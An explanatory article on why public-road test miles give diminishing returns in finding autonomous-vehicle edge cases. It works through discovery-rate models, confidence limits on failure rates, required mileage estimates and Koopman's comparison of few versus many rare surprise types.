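# Diminishing returns from road miles in the search for autonomous-vehicle edge cases

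## What test miles are for and how discovery slows

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck driven by software that relies on cameras, radar, laser sensors and maps. Developers test these vehicles partly on public roads, largely to find situations that nobody anticipated in the design. The early miles usually turn up many of these situations and later miles turn up fewer, until a test fleet may drive for weeks without meeting anything new. This is a pattern of diminishing returns, in which each further mile yields less than the one before. A long quiet stretch of testing can be decent evidence that the vehicle now fails rarely, but it is almost no evidence that few kinds of failure remain undiscovered. The difference matters for safety because people draw both conclusions from it.

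### Edge cases, corner cases and types

The autonomous-vehicle industry calls unusual situations edge cases, though people use the term loosely. Ed Olson, who runs the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, likes the example of a person walking down the street with a disco ball (Tech Brew, February 2026). Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, and two co-authors define the term more tightly in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019). They define an edge case as a rare situation that still "needs specific design attention" before the vehicle can deal with it reasonably and safely. Though rare, the situation will come up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem, and the design process missed it. Once engineers have identified and handled it, it is no longer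 an edge case.

A corner case is a combination of ordinary operating conditions, such as an iced-over road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, though the combination may be rare. If the vehicle can handle the scene without special design work, it is only a corner case. It becomes an edge case when it is infrequent and the combination has some new effect on the system. Even a light haze that no human driver would remark on can be an edge case if it makes the perception software fail.

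The same scene can be an edge case for one system and routine for another. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recounts that his team examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A road worker in a yellow jacket was an edge case for that system but would be unremarkable to one trained on plenty of roadworks.

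In that essay Koopman goes further and defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represents, however common it is on the road. Tech Brew describes an opposite industry usage, in which robotaxis' trouble with school buses often does not count as an edge case because school buses are common. For studying how discovery slows, it makes sense to require both rarity and a missing capability, because common failures surface early and contribute little to the slowdown.

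Counting discoveries also requires a unit. The unit here is the edge-case type, a group of situations that one fix would cover. Suppose a vehicle fails to detect a worker in a yellow jacket and, later, a child in a yellow raincoat. If retraining on yellow clothing fixes both failures, they belong to one type and count as one discovery. This definition can be hard to apply because engineers learn which situations a fix covers only by trying it, and Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix the original problem.

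### Two jobs for a test mile

The first purpose of road testing is to find unknown problems. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019) treat it as a way to discover requirements in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, written with other academics and the British developer Five AI. Their list of things to look for includes novel hazards, road signs specific to one place or event, plausible but misleading map data, situations in which sensors fail, and odd behavior by other people because an autonomous vehicle is present. A confirmed discovery leads to a new requirement, a more faithful simulator, a new test case or a combination of these. They call the task "necessarily incomplete", partly because the world keeps changing.

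The second job is to demonstrate a low failure rate. The same group estimates that this would take billions of highly varied miles on each individual build of hardware and software. Fixing a newly discovered problem creates a new build, and Koopman, Kane and Black argue that a developer generally cannot take credit for miles driven before the last change that could affect safety. The more problems a developer finds and fixes, the more often it would have to restart the demonstration.

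The two jobs also call for different routes. A team looking for surprises should send its vehicles to school gates at closing time and out into hailstorms, while a team estimating a failure rate needs the mix of miles that the deployed fleet will drive. Software testers face the same conflict. *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988) notes that they may want to concentrate on the inputs most likely to expose bugs, but that removing this bias from the reliability estimate takes perfect knowledge of how people will use the program. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) recommends separating the goals of testing instead of using one pool of miles for all of them.

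### Supervised, driverless and simulated miles

On a supervised mile, the software drives and a human safety driver can take over. The driver must know what normal behaviour looks like, notice a departure from it and react in time. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, asks what the driver could do if the vehicle suddenly turned left into oncoming traffic. When the driver steps in early, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done, so the record of failures partly reflects how cautious the driver was.

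A driverless mile is one with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, distinguishes these miles in its announcements from autonomous miles driven with a specialist present. In the summer of 2026 it was starting to drive a new Hyundai model autonomously with a specialist present, while preparing to operate in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa with no specialist behind the wheel. Waymo counted 271.3 million driverless miles, which it calls "rider-only", through June 2026. Robotaxi companies still employ remote assistants to help when a vehicle's software is uncertain, for instance about the colour of a traffic light, and Koopman considers them essential to how current services handle edge cases.

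A developer can run enormous numbers of simulated miles cheaply in software, but Koopman's summary is that simulation, like driving on a closed course, tests only things that somebody has thought of. A simulator can repeat a known type of edge case many thousands of times, but it is less useful for finding types that nobody has imagined. It therefore makes little sense to add simulated miles to road miles when measuring how much of the world a developer has sampled.

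### A model of discovery

A simple mathematical model describes the slowdown. It comes from a family that Miller (1985) analysed for software bugs in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, and it applies to driving if miles replace running time.

Give each edge-case type i an arrival rate λᵢ, the average number of times it turns up per mile. Suppose that its arrivals are random and independent of one another, which statisticians call a Poisson process and often use for rare events. Now divide a drive of m miles into many tiny stretches. Each carries a very small chance of an arrival, and the chance that all of them stay empty multiplies out to

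P(type i still unseen after m miles) = e^(−λᵢm)

where e is about 2.718. The chance that testing has found the type is one minus this. Adding up over all types gives the expected number found:

Expected types found = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢm))

The discovery rate, meaning new types found per mile at a given point in testing, is the slope of that curve:

Discovery rate = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢm)

Every term in this sum shrinks as m grows, so the expected discovery rate falls as long as conditions stay the same, even when testing is done well. Frequent types tend to turn up first, and those not yet found take longer to encounter. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. That figure does not count edge-case types, but it gives some idea of how much driving each useful observation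 takes.

The last sum is also the expected residual rate, where the residual rate is the summed arrival rate of all types not yet found. Type i contributes λᵢ to the residual rate if it is still unseen, which has probability e^(−λᵢm), and nothing otherwise, so the expected total is Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢm). The two rates match because a new find is an arrival of a type that nobody had found before. If engineers fix every found type perfectly, the rate of new finds at the end of testing equals the rate at which vehicles will still encounter surprises on the road.

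*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, applies this reasoning to the decision to deploy: a team that meets a new surprise every hour in testing should expect about the same rate just after launch. Marcel Böhme reached a similar result for fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many generated inputs. His paper *STADS* (2018) treats distinct program behaviours as an ecologist treats species, and measures residual risk by the probability that the next input reveals a new species. His companion paper, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), adds that if a campaign has exposed no error, an estimate of this probability gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because the first error would itself be a new species.

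Take an invented vehicle with just three edge-case types, which arrive once per 10,000 miles, once per million and once per 100 million.

| Miles driven | Expected types found, of 3 | Discovery rate, which is also the residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | one per 9,900 miles |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | one per 26,500 miles |
| 100,000 | 1.10 | one per 1.09 million miles |
| 1 million | 1.64 | one per 2.65 million miles |
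| 10 million | 2.10 | one per 110 million miles |

After a million miles, the most frequent type is expected to have appeared 100 times, so testers have almost certainly found it. The middle type is expected to have appeared once, which leaves a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that it is still unseen. For the rarest type, that chance is 99%. The first 100,000 miles yield 1.10 expected discoveries, and the next 900,000 add 0.55.

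These figures are averages over many imaginary test programmes. The average residual rate at a million miles is one surprise per 2.65 million miles, but no single vehicle has that rate. If the middle type has been fixed by then, surprises will arrive at most about once per 100 million miles. If it is still there, they will arrive about once per million.

### Assumptions behind the identity

Miller lists four assumptions: inputs come independently from one fixed pattern of use, the machine is in the same internal state each time, fixes are perfect, and bugs do not interact. Driving fits none of them well. Inputs are not independent, because Halloween costumes and blizzards reach many vehicles in a fleet at once, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out. A fix can introduce a new fault. Bugs can also interact, and Miller cites experiments at a NASA laboratory in which a program with two bugs could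 fail more often than their separate failure rates would imply.

The fixed pattern of use probably matters most in practice. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) warns that the "per mile value" of test data quickly deteriorates when most of the miles come from repeatedly tested, low-traffic highways. In the model's terms, the falling discovery rate on those highways estimates the residual rate only for those highways. Moving the vehicle to a city centre, or otherwise changing its operating domain, changes the arrival rates, and the discovery rate can then jump back up.

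Discovery also depends on the team noticing new types when they occur. If a team recognises only one in ten arrivals of an unfound type, because the other nine did no visible harm, its rate of new finds is a tenth of the true residual rate, and its discovery curve makes the remaining risk look smaller than it is.

Even if every assumption holds, a developer can measure the current discovery rate fairly well without knowing how fast it will fall. Miller compared two models of the same invented failure data, one with a constant rate of new bugs and one with a declining rate. Over the first 100 units of time, the models differed by no more than the noise in the data. Over the next 100, their forecasts of new bugs differed by a factor of about two.

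### Low rates, many types and large fleets

Many types can remain unseen even when the residual rate is low. If the three-type vehicle also faced a thousand more types, each arriving once per 100 billion miles, those types together would arrive once per 100 million miles. After a million test miles, they would raise the residual rate by less than 3%, which no test programme could detect, but they would raise the expected number of unseen types from 1.4 to about 1,001. Engineers speak of a heavy tail when very many such types together account for much of the risk.

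Even a large testing campaign can miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a campaign with 10 billion simulated miles, built on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. By the formula above, a type of event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recorded data and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. They point out that many such events, each too rare to have been seen, can together occur more often than once per 100 million miles. That could invalidate a claim that fatal mishaps are at least that far apart.

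A deployed fleet covers miles much faster than a test programme, so it meets the remaining surprises more often. In 2026 Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to repeat a million-mile test programme in less than two days. At a residual rate of one new surprise per 2.65 million miles, a fleet driving that much would meet about three every fortnight. Even a type that occurs once per 100 million miles would appear about twice a year, though the test programme had a 1% chance of finding it.

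## What a million failure-free miles shows

A test fleet's record of a million miles without a failure means little until someone defines failure, because a fleet can drive that far without a death and still have many minor collisions. When Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles, it also published a paper on the contact events during those miles. Once a developer has chosen which event to count, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is plausible given a clean record, but it puts no limit on how many types of edge case remain unseen.

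### The 3/m limit

Call the average number of counted failures per mile Λ, the Greek capital lambda. If failures arrive at random and independently, the chance of a clean record follows the same formula as the chance that a single type stays unseen:

P(no failures in m miles) = e^(−Λm)

The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. Statisticians commonly stop believing in the luck when its chance falls below 5%. Setting e^(−Λm) equal to 0.05 and solving for Λ gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

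Λ = −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

A million miles without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle averages at most about 3 failures per million miles, or one per 334,000 miles. That limit is three times the one per million that many people would guess. A vehicle that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and a vehicle that averages two still has a 14% chance. The chance drops to 5% only when the average reaches three.

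The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. That chance depends on how likely the various rates seemed before the test began, so it cannot be calculated from the mileage alone.

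### Deaths, injuries and crashes

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to road deaths. US traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a separate trial that the vehicle either passes or fails. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ, so n clean miles give a confidence of C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives

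n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With R at 99.9999989% and C at 95%, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. The 3/m rule gives almost the same figure, because the two formulas barely differ at rates this low. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the requirement falls to about 64 million miles.

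A million miles without a death is far too few to show that an autonomous vehicle is as safe as human drivers. At 95% confidence, it rules out only death rates above 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. A vehicle with the average US death rate would complete a million miles without a death 99% of the time, and one with ten times that rate would do so 90% of the time.

Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the vehicle is probably no deadlier than human driving. Proving that it is safer takes many more miles. For a vehicle whose true death rate is 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock estimate about 5 billion miles, and even then the vehicle would pass the test only half the time. Raising its chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles. If the vehicle is only 5% better, the same 80% chance takes 215 billion miles, because it takes more deaths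 to tell two rates apart when they are closer together.

More common events need fewer miles:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, from a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
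| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A million failure-free miles is at least the right order of magnitude for assessing crash rates. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, argued that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. He read a figure of about a million miles from RAND's graph, which a hundred cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

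Whether a million failure-free miles is enough depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. People report 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and matching that rate requires 1.6 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock also give an estimate of 382, which allows for unreported crashes and lowers the requirement to about 784,000 miles. The higher rate is a fair benchmark only if the developer also counts its own minor crashes, which makes a million miles without a crash hard to achieve. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles up to 2015, seven of them too minor to require a report to the state.

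The human death rate has changed little since 2013. The latest official estimate is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for January to June 2026, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 press release by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Showing that autonomous vehicles match that rate would take 294 million death-free miles. But the first half of the year tends to be less deadly than the second, and Kalra and Paddock used a full year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the full-year rate for 2025 at 1.10, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles, almost exactly RAND's figure.

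Fleets have changed much more than the benchmark. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in 2026, a fleet would cover 272 million miles in about 68 weeks. But a fleet of that size is already in public service, so it cannot supply the proof before release that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. The calculation also still requires a record with no deaths. In December 2025, the CleanTechnica commentary *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* called Waymo's 96 million passenger miles far too small a sample for judging deaths. The formula supports this, since at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, a vehicle no safer than average human driving would have about a 35% chance of covering 96 million miles without a death.

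### Why the number of unseen types has no limit

The 3/m limit applies to the combined rate of all failures, but a million-mile test can easily miss a particular type of edge case. A type that occurs on average once per 10 million miles has a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of not occurring in a million.

Now suppose that thirty unseen types of edge case remain, that each occurs once per 100 million miles, and that every occurrence causes a failure. Together they occur 0.3 times per million miles on average, so the chance of driving a million miles without a failure is e^(−0.3), or 74%. If only one occurrence in ten caused a crash, and the developer counted only crashes, the chance of a million miles with no counted failure would be 97%.

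If there were 30,000 types instead of thirty, each arriving once per 100 billion miles, the summed arrival rate would be the same, and so would the 74% chance of seeing none of them in a million miles. Driving further without a failure does not resolve this ambiguity. Over a billion miles, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none of thirty types that each arrive once per 100 billion miles, and the same chance of seeing none of thirty million types that are each a million times rarer.

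To put an upper limit on the number of unseen types, a developer has to assume a minimum rate for each type. If every type occurs at least once per 100 million miles, a million failure-free miles limits the number of unseen types to about 300, because 300 types at that rate would together occur 3 times per million miles. If the minimum rate is once per billion miles, the limit is 3,000. A failure-free record provides no evidence for either minimum rate.

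A million failure-free miles limits the average rate of the event counted, including failures from causes that nobody has thought of. No single type of failure can be more frequent than all types combined, so a clean million miles also practically rules out an unfound type that causes a failure every 50,000 miles. The overall rate is the right measure for deciding whether the same vehicle may keep driving the same roads, because failures hurt people whatever their type. The number of types matters for other decisions, such as how much repair work to plan for, or what to expect when the vehicle moves to a city where some of the rare types are common.

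### The odds of a second clean million

A regulator or passenger cares mostly about the miles still to come. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that, with little prior knowledge, a failure-free run gives only about even odds that an equally long failure-free run will follow.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one mile, and suppose that every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test. A vehicle with failure chance p completes n clean miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and for 2n miles it is 1/(2n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a vehicle with n clean miles behind it will complete n more:

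P(n more clean miles, given n clean miles) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

The figure of one-half depends on the prior chosen to represent ignorance. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to very low failure rates and raises the chance to about 71%.

Forecasts over shorter distances are more reliable. On the first calculation, a vehicle with a million failure-free miles has a 91% chance of completing another 100,000 without failure, and the chance stays above 95% only for about the next 53,000 miles. Waymo's fleet in 2026 covered that distance in a little over two hours. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that works within this limitation by tying a staged deployment to forecasts over a limited future distance. The developer contains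 the risk early on, and the forecasts tighten as safe miles accumulate.

### Evidence from before the road test

Before road testing, a developer usually has evidence from simulation and design reviews, and often a simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines such evidence with road miles using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor first states how probable each possible failure rate is and then updates those probabilities on the test results. When testing produces few or no failures, the starting probabilities strongly affect the conclusion. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely arrives at a figure within one mile of RAND's 275 million miles.

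Few assessors could defend a complete set of starting probabilities. The paper's method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only a few statements that they can defend, and then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. In the main example, the developer aims for a death rate ε that is one hundredth of the human rate p, and the assessor has prior confidence θ that the vehicle already meets this goal.

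For a clean record, the worst case is that the vehicle either only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is only just worse than human drivers, with probability 1 − θ. A vehicle only just worse than human drivers is the bad vehicle most likely to produce a clean record, and so the hardest one to expose. A clean run of n miles multiplies the odds in favour of the good vehicle by e^((p−ε)n). For 95% confidence those odds must reach 19 to 1, so

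n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

An assessor with a prior confidence of 90% needs 69 million death-free miles, a quarter of RAND's figure, while one with 10% needs 476 million. The method roughly agrees with RAND when the assessor starts at 50%. An assessor who starts at 95% already has the required confidence and needs no road miles. One million death-free miles raises an assessor's confidence only from 90% to 90.1%.

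The saving in miles therefore comes from the prior, so the argument depends on how well the 90% can be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that developers had concluded, by similar methods, were free of safety faults, and finding what fraction revealed none in long operation. A simple emergency-stop system may have such a history. A complete driving system built on machine learning has few comparable predecessors, and 90% confidence that it is already a hundred times safer than human drivers is a lot to assume before it has driven on a public road.

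The reduction in required miles also disappears once deaths occur. Even with 90% prior confidence, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles to show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, compared with 5 billion for the classical method.

### Assumptions behind the mileage

All these calculations assume that the test miles resemble one another and future miles. Miles driven on earlier software therefore don't automatically count, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts only tests of the same version as support for a reliability claim.

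Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more test miles an update might require. Suppose that version A has driven 69 million death-free miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that version B is no worse, version B still needs about 19 million death-free miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, version B needs around 170 million, far more than version A needed from scratch. It needs more because the assessor had 90% confidence that version A met its safety goal, but is only 80% sure that version B is at least as safe as version A. The same figures apply when an unchanged vehicle moves to a new city.

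A developer might argue that miles driven with earlier software still count as evidence if the safety system stays the same while the learned software changes. If that system catches most dangerous errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because new software makes different errors and the safety system may catch fewer of them.

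The failure rate depends on the routes as well as the software, and a low average can hide a much higher rate in uncommon conditions. If 1% of test miles are in heavy rain, a clean million includes only 10,000 rainy miles, and the upper limit on the failure rate in rain is one per 3,340 miles. A service that expands into a wetter city would have to rely on this weaker limit. CleanTechnica raises a similar concern about Waymo's record, which comes from certain cities, some with little variation in weather.

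Independence is harder to judge, because a large fleet can drive a million miles in a day or two, all in the same weather. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* lists storms, holidays, clock changes, leap seconds and coordinated attacks on a security flaw among the events that can affect many vehicles at once. Two days of driving will usually include none of these, however large the fleet. For such hazards, the number of separate days and seasons in the record is a better guide than the number of miles.

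A human safety driver can also make the software look safer than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that safety drivers prevent nine out of ten crashes. A million crash-free miles then puts the upper limit on the crash rate at 3 per million miles with a safety driver and 30 per million, or one crash per 33,400 miles, without one. Developers can analyse each intervention afterwards to estimate what the vehicle would have done. Salako and Muhammad discuss the same problem for a software monitor that overrides the main driving software. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it, and their answer depends on the model they use.

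A developer also can't assume that safety drivers prevent the same share of crashes every year. Zhao and colleagues think better automation will probably make drivers less able to step in when needed, because it affects their trust in the vehicle and their awareness of the road.

Coarse records are another source of error. A log may record that a safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked when there was no danger or missed a real one. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

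## Philip Koopman's comparison of few and many rare surprises

A million failure-free miles is as consistent with 30 undiscovered types of edge case as with 30,000. Only much longer testing would reveal the difference. Koopman illustrated this with two hypothetical examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 NASA workshop talk. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. World A has 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while world B has 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

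 In the second, world B, they come from 100,000 types, each arriving once per 100 billion miles.

In both cases, surprises arrive at a combined rate of one per million miles, so the first million miles has a 37% chance of containing none. Koopman then asked what situation a developer would be in after a billion miles of testing.

### A billion miles in worlds A and B

The discovery model gives the answer, if engineers perfectly fix each type the first time it appears:

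| Miles driven | Types found in A, of 100 | Miles per remaining surprise in A | Types found in B, of 100,000 | Miles per remaining surprise in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1.01 million | 1 | 1.00 million |
| 100 million | 63 | 2.72 million | 100 | 1.00 million |
| 1 billion | nearly 100 | 22 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |

In world A, each type has appeared about ten times by the end, and Koopman says that "with luck" the developer has fixed everything. The 22 billion miles is an average over many imaginary test programmes. In about 99.5% of them, the developer would have found all 100 types and would meet no more surprises. In nearly all the rest, the developer would have missed one type, which appears once per 100 million miles.

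In world B, the same billion miles uncovers about 1% of the types. After 995 successful repairs, the average distance between surprises has grown from 1.00 to 1.01 million miles. Halving the surprise rate would take 69 billion miles, compared with 69 million in world A. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in 2026, driving those distances would take more than 330 years in world B and about 17 weeks in world A.

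Testing yields diminishing returns in both worlds, but for different reasons. In world A, the team finds fewer new types of surprise per mile because the vehicle has improved. A team that has stopped finding anything new after a billion miles has little left to find. In world B, the team still finds a new type about every million miles, but fixing each one barely improves safety. The first fix lengthens the average gap between surprises by about 10,000 miles in world A, but by only 10 miles in world B.

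The number of problems fixed is therefore a poor measure of progress. After 100 million miles, the team in world B has fixed 100 types of surprise and the team in world A only 63. But the vehicle in world A now goes 2.7 times as far between surprises as it did at the start, while the distance in world B has barely changed.

### Mixtures and power laws

Real roads probably contain both kinds of surprise. Suppose that half the surprise rate comes from 50 types like those in world A and half from 50,000 types like those in world B. A billion miles of driving removes nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so the distance between surprises doubles to about 2 million miles. Another nine billion miles would increase it only to 2.2 million. Koopman calls this kind of limit a testing ceiling.

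A smoother mixture has types at every level of rarity, with more of them at each lower level. In many such populations, the number of types found grows as a power of the mileage:

Types found = c·mᵃ

where c is a constant and a lies between 0 and 1. The slope of this curve gives the discovery rate and, as before, the residual rate:

Residual rate = a·c·mᵃ⁻¹

Suppose a is 0.5 and a fleet has found 100 types of surprise in its first million miles. It then meets a new type every 20,000 miles. After 100 million miles, it has found 1,000 types and meets a new one every 200,000 miles. After 10 billion miles, it has found 10,000 types and meets a new one every 2 million miles. Each tenfold cut in the rate of new types requires a hundred times the mileage and ten times the total repairs.

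The cost depends heavily on a:

| Value of a | Multiple of the mileage needed for a tenfold cut in residual rate | Multiple of the types found by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A higher value of a means testing keeps finding new types of surprise more readily, which might make the test programme look productive. It also means the risk falls more slowly, because more of it comes from types too rare for testing to have found.

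Such a power law can't continue forever if the number of types is finite. Once the fleet has driven far enough to meet even the rarest types several times, it finds almost no new ones, as in world A. But that distance may be far more than any fleet will drive.

### The worst case for a given number of types

A developer who knows how many edge-case types exist, but not how often each occurs, can still calculate a limit on the residual rate. Bishop and Bloomfield derived this limit for software faults in their 1996 paper *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, and the same argument works for edge-case types.

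A type with arrival rate λ adds λe^(−λm) to the expected residual rate after m miles. This is small for a frequent type, because testers have almost certainly found it, and small for a very rare type, because it hardly ever arrives. The worst type lies in between. Differentiating with respect to λ gives e^(−λm)(1 − λm), which is zero when λ = 1/m, so the most troublesome type is one that arrives on average once in the distance already driven. It contributes 1/(e·m), and no type can contribute more. For N types, therefore,

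Residual rate ≤ N/(e·m)

With 100 types, the expected residual rate after a billion test miles is at most one surprise per 27 million miles, whatever the individual arrival rates. With 100,000 types, the limit is one per 27,000 miles. That limit doesn't help the developer in world B, whose vehicle already averaged a million miles between surprises before any fixes. World A meets its limit exactly at 100 million test miles, when every type's arrival rate equals 1/m.

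The formula also gives the test mileage needed to reach a target rate. To guarantee an expected rate of no more than one surprise per 100 million miles, a developer needs about 37 million test miles for each type of surprise present at the start, or 3.7 billion miles for 100 types and 3.7 trillion for 100,000.

The limit is often too pessimistic, because real types of surprise differ in how often they occur. Suppose 100 types are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from once per 10,000 miles to once per billion miles, with 20 in each tenfold band. After 10 million miles, the expected residual rate is about one surprise per 1.15 million miles, compared with a worst case of one per 272,000. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that for a spread of five factors of ten, like this one, the worst case overstates the rate by a factor of 4.2. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution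 for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit from earlier findings that software fault rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Their 1996 paper also considers the case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults. In that case, the failure rate stays the same no matter how long testing and repair continue. World B is close to this extreme.

The derivation rests on much the same assumptions as the discovery model, including fixed arrival rates and perfect fixes. Bishop and Bloomfield also worked out what happens when those assumptions fail. If engineers need to see a fault several times before they can fix it, the limit rises in proportion, so needing three failures per fix triples it. The failure rate also rises again when the software moves to a new mode of use, because it has no running time there. Field data from a telephone exchange fit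 this pattern. Its average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the worst case, but it dropped as operators installed the equipment at new sites with different configurations and uses.

The larger obstacle for driving is estimating N. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, and in three of their comparisons with real data, Bishop and Bloomfield assumed there were 50% more faults than were already known. Nobody has a comparable way to count the edge cases on a road network, and if N could be 100 or 100,000, the limit varies by a factor of a thousand.

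### The measured cost of new finds in fuzzing

Researchers have measured how the effort needed for each new find rises in software fuzzing. For *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers. They counted bugs and, because bugs are scarce, also counted the parts of each program that the inputs had reached.

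They found that finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines yields one extra bug in a given time, the next extra bug requires doubling them again. In a set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating new finds to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. Adding machines helped more with finding the same bugs again. Vulnerabilities that one machine took nearly six hours to expose took 512 machines less than a minute.

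Böhme and Falk estimated how those larger fleets would perform by dividing the times recorded in their runs by the number of machines, on the optimistic assumption that machines can share discoveries without delay. Their result therefore describes longer testing as much as testing on more machines, which strengthens the comparison with road miles.

Exponential growth in the testing needed for each new find is less of a problem for safety than a power law, although it sounds worse. If each tenfold increase in testing yields the same number of new types, the discovery rate and the residual rate both fall in proportion to 1/m. A tenfold cut in risk then takes ten times the testing, compared with a hundred times under a power law with a = 0.5. The evenly spread population of 100 types behaves this way, with each tenfold increase in mileage yielding about 20 more types. Böhme and Falk reproduced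 their fuzzing curves by simulating 1,000 types with a similar spread.

Böhme and Falk point out that the law fails when all types are equally likely, as they are in both of Koopman's worlds. In world B, the number of finds grows almost in proportion to mileage for the first billion miles. Some programs also departed from the straight line. For three programs in one group of six, exponentially more machines did not produce even a linear increase in new test inputs worth keeping. Coverage of libxml2, another program in that group, rose unexpectedly late in the run. Three months of fuzzing showed two separate phases of growth, and a forecast based on the first would have missed the second.

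Fuzzing resembles road testing in that both sample a huge space of situations and meet the common ones first. But a fuzzer generates its own inputs, and both tools in the study favoured inputs that reached new parts of a program. Security researchers who commented on the results said that a better fuzzer could reduce the effort needed for each discovery by orders of magnitude. A developer testing on public roads can choose routes and times of day, but other people and the weather determine most of what happens. A fuzzer can also reset a program and run an input again, and a crash is usually easier to recognise than a poor driving decision. The study is good evidence that new discoveries can require exponentially more testing when rarity varies widely, but it does not show how the rarity of situations is distributed on the road.

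### The case against drive-fail-fix

Drive-fail-fix means driving a vehicle until it fails, fixing the cause and driving on. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 post summarising a position paper by Koopman, argues that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* explains why by describing a situation close to world B, in which removing even many defects from an "essentially infinite-size pool" of rarely activated ones hardly helps.

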